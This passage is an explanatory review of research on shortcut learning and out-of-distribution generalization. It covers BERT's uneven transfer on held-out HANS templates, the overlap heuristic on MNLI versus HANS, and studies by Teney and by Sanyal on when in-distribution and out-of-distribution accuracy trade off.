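McCoy and colleagues checked for this by leaving six of the 30 templates out of the added training data at a time and testing on those six. BERT's results were very uneven:

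| Template left out | Correct label | Original BERT (%) | After training on the others (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | non-entailment | 0 | 100 |
| Prepositional phrase | non-entailment | 25 | 97 |
| Relative clause | non-entailment | 18 | 84 |
| Conjunction | non-entailment | 39 | 8 |
| Passive | non-entailment | 0 | 0 |
| Passive | entailment | 100 | 0 |

The first three rows show real transfer, but the last shows a new shortcut. The training data still contained passives that don't entail their hypotheses, and BERT apparently learned that passives never entail their hypotheses. With all the templates included, BERT also improved on an outside set of comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". Accuracy on non-entailments rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. BERT learned something more general than the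 templates, but it did best on sentences that resembled them.

Joshi and colleagues found that even ordinary BERT doesn't apply the overlap rule equally across datasets. On MNLI development pairs where more than 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise, it classified 82.5% of the non-entailments correctly, compared with 12.9% on HANS. For RoBERTa-large the figures were 93.6% and 56.2%. The MNLI pairs are easier, because they include ones without complete overlap and some contain a negation that signals non-entailment. Still, much of the failure on HANS seems to come from constructions that are rare in MNLI, and learning those constructions needn't lower MNLI accuracy.

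### Do the two accuracies move in opposite directions?

Earlier studies of many models often found that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together, and some never saw the opposite. Teney and colleagues argue that these studies could have missed a trade-off because of the models they chose. They used Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in images of lymph-node tissue, in which the test images come from a different hospital. They retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks, each with ten seeds and for one to ten epochs. They also trained 24,000 classifiers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features.

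Teney and colleagues found that, for nearly every pretrained network, classifiers with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower out-of-distribution accuracy beyond a certain point. This pattern disappeared when they pooled all ten networks and kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten epochs. They found inverse patterns to some extent on four of five other datasets. They also cite published results that show an inverse pattern on three NLI benchmarks, and question-answering results by the same researchers, with milder shifts, in which the two accuracies rose together.

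In a later study, *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found narrower conditions for the trade-off. They added wrong labels to two image datasets with shortcuts, one of coloured digits and one of satellite photographs, and trained more than 400 models on the satellite photographs. In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy moved in opposite directions when the models fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. The two accuracies rose together when there were no wrong labels and, less clearly, when training stopped before the models had memorised the wrong labels.

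Sanyal and colleagues explain that a model can memorise a wrong label only by using features unrelated to the task. Those features do little harm until their distribution changes. In a linear simulation with wrong labels, more training data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy, because the number of wrong labels grew too. Teney and colleagues also doubt that more data of the same kind would help, since it has the same biases. The narrowing gaps in the digit experiments are consistent with this, since a larger sample there gave the models more of the evidence they lacked.

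An inverse correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy describes only the models already trained, and a better model may do well on both. On Camelyon17, the best published methods build in extra knowledge about the task and beat every classifier in Teney and colleagues' experiments on both measures. BERT also hasn't reached a point where more robustness on HANS requires lower accuracy on MNLI, because the 100 BERT models that McCoy, Min and Linzen trained differed greatly in robustness but hardly at all in MNLI accuracy.
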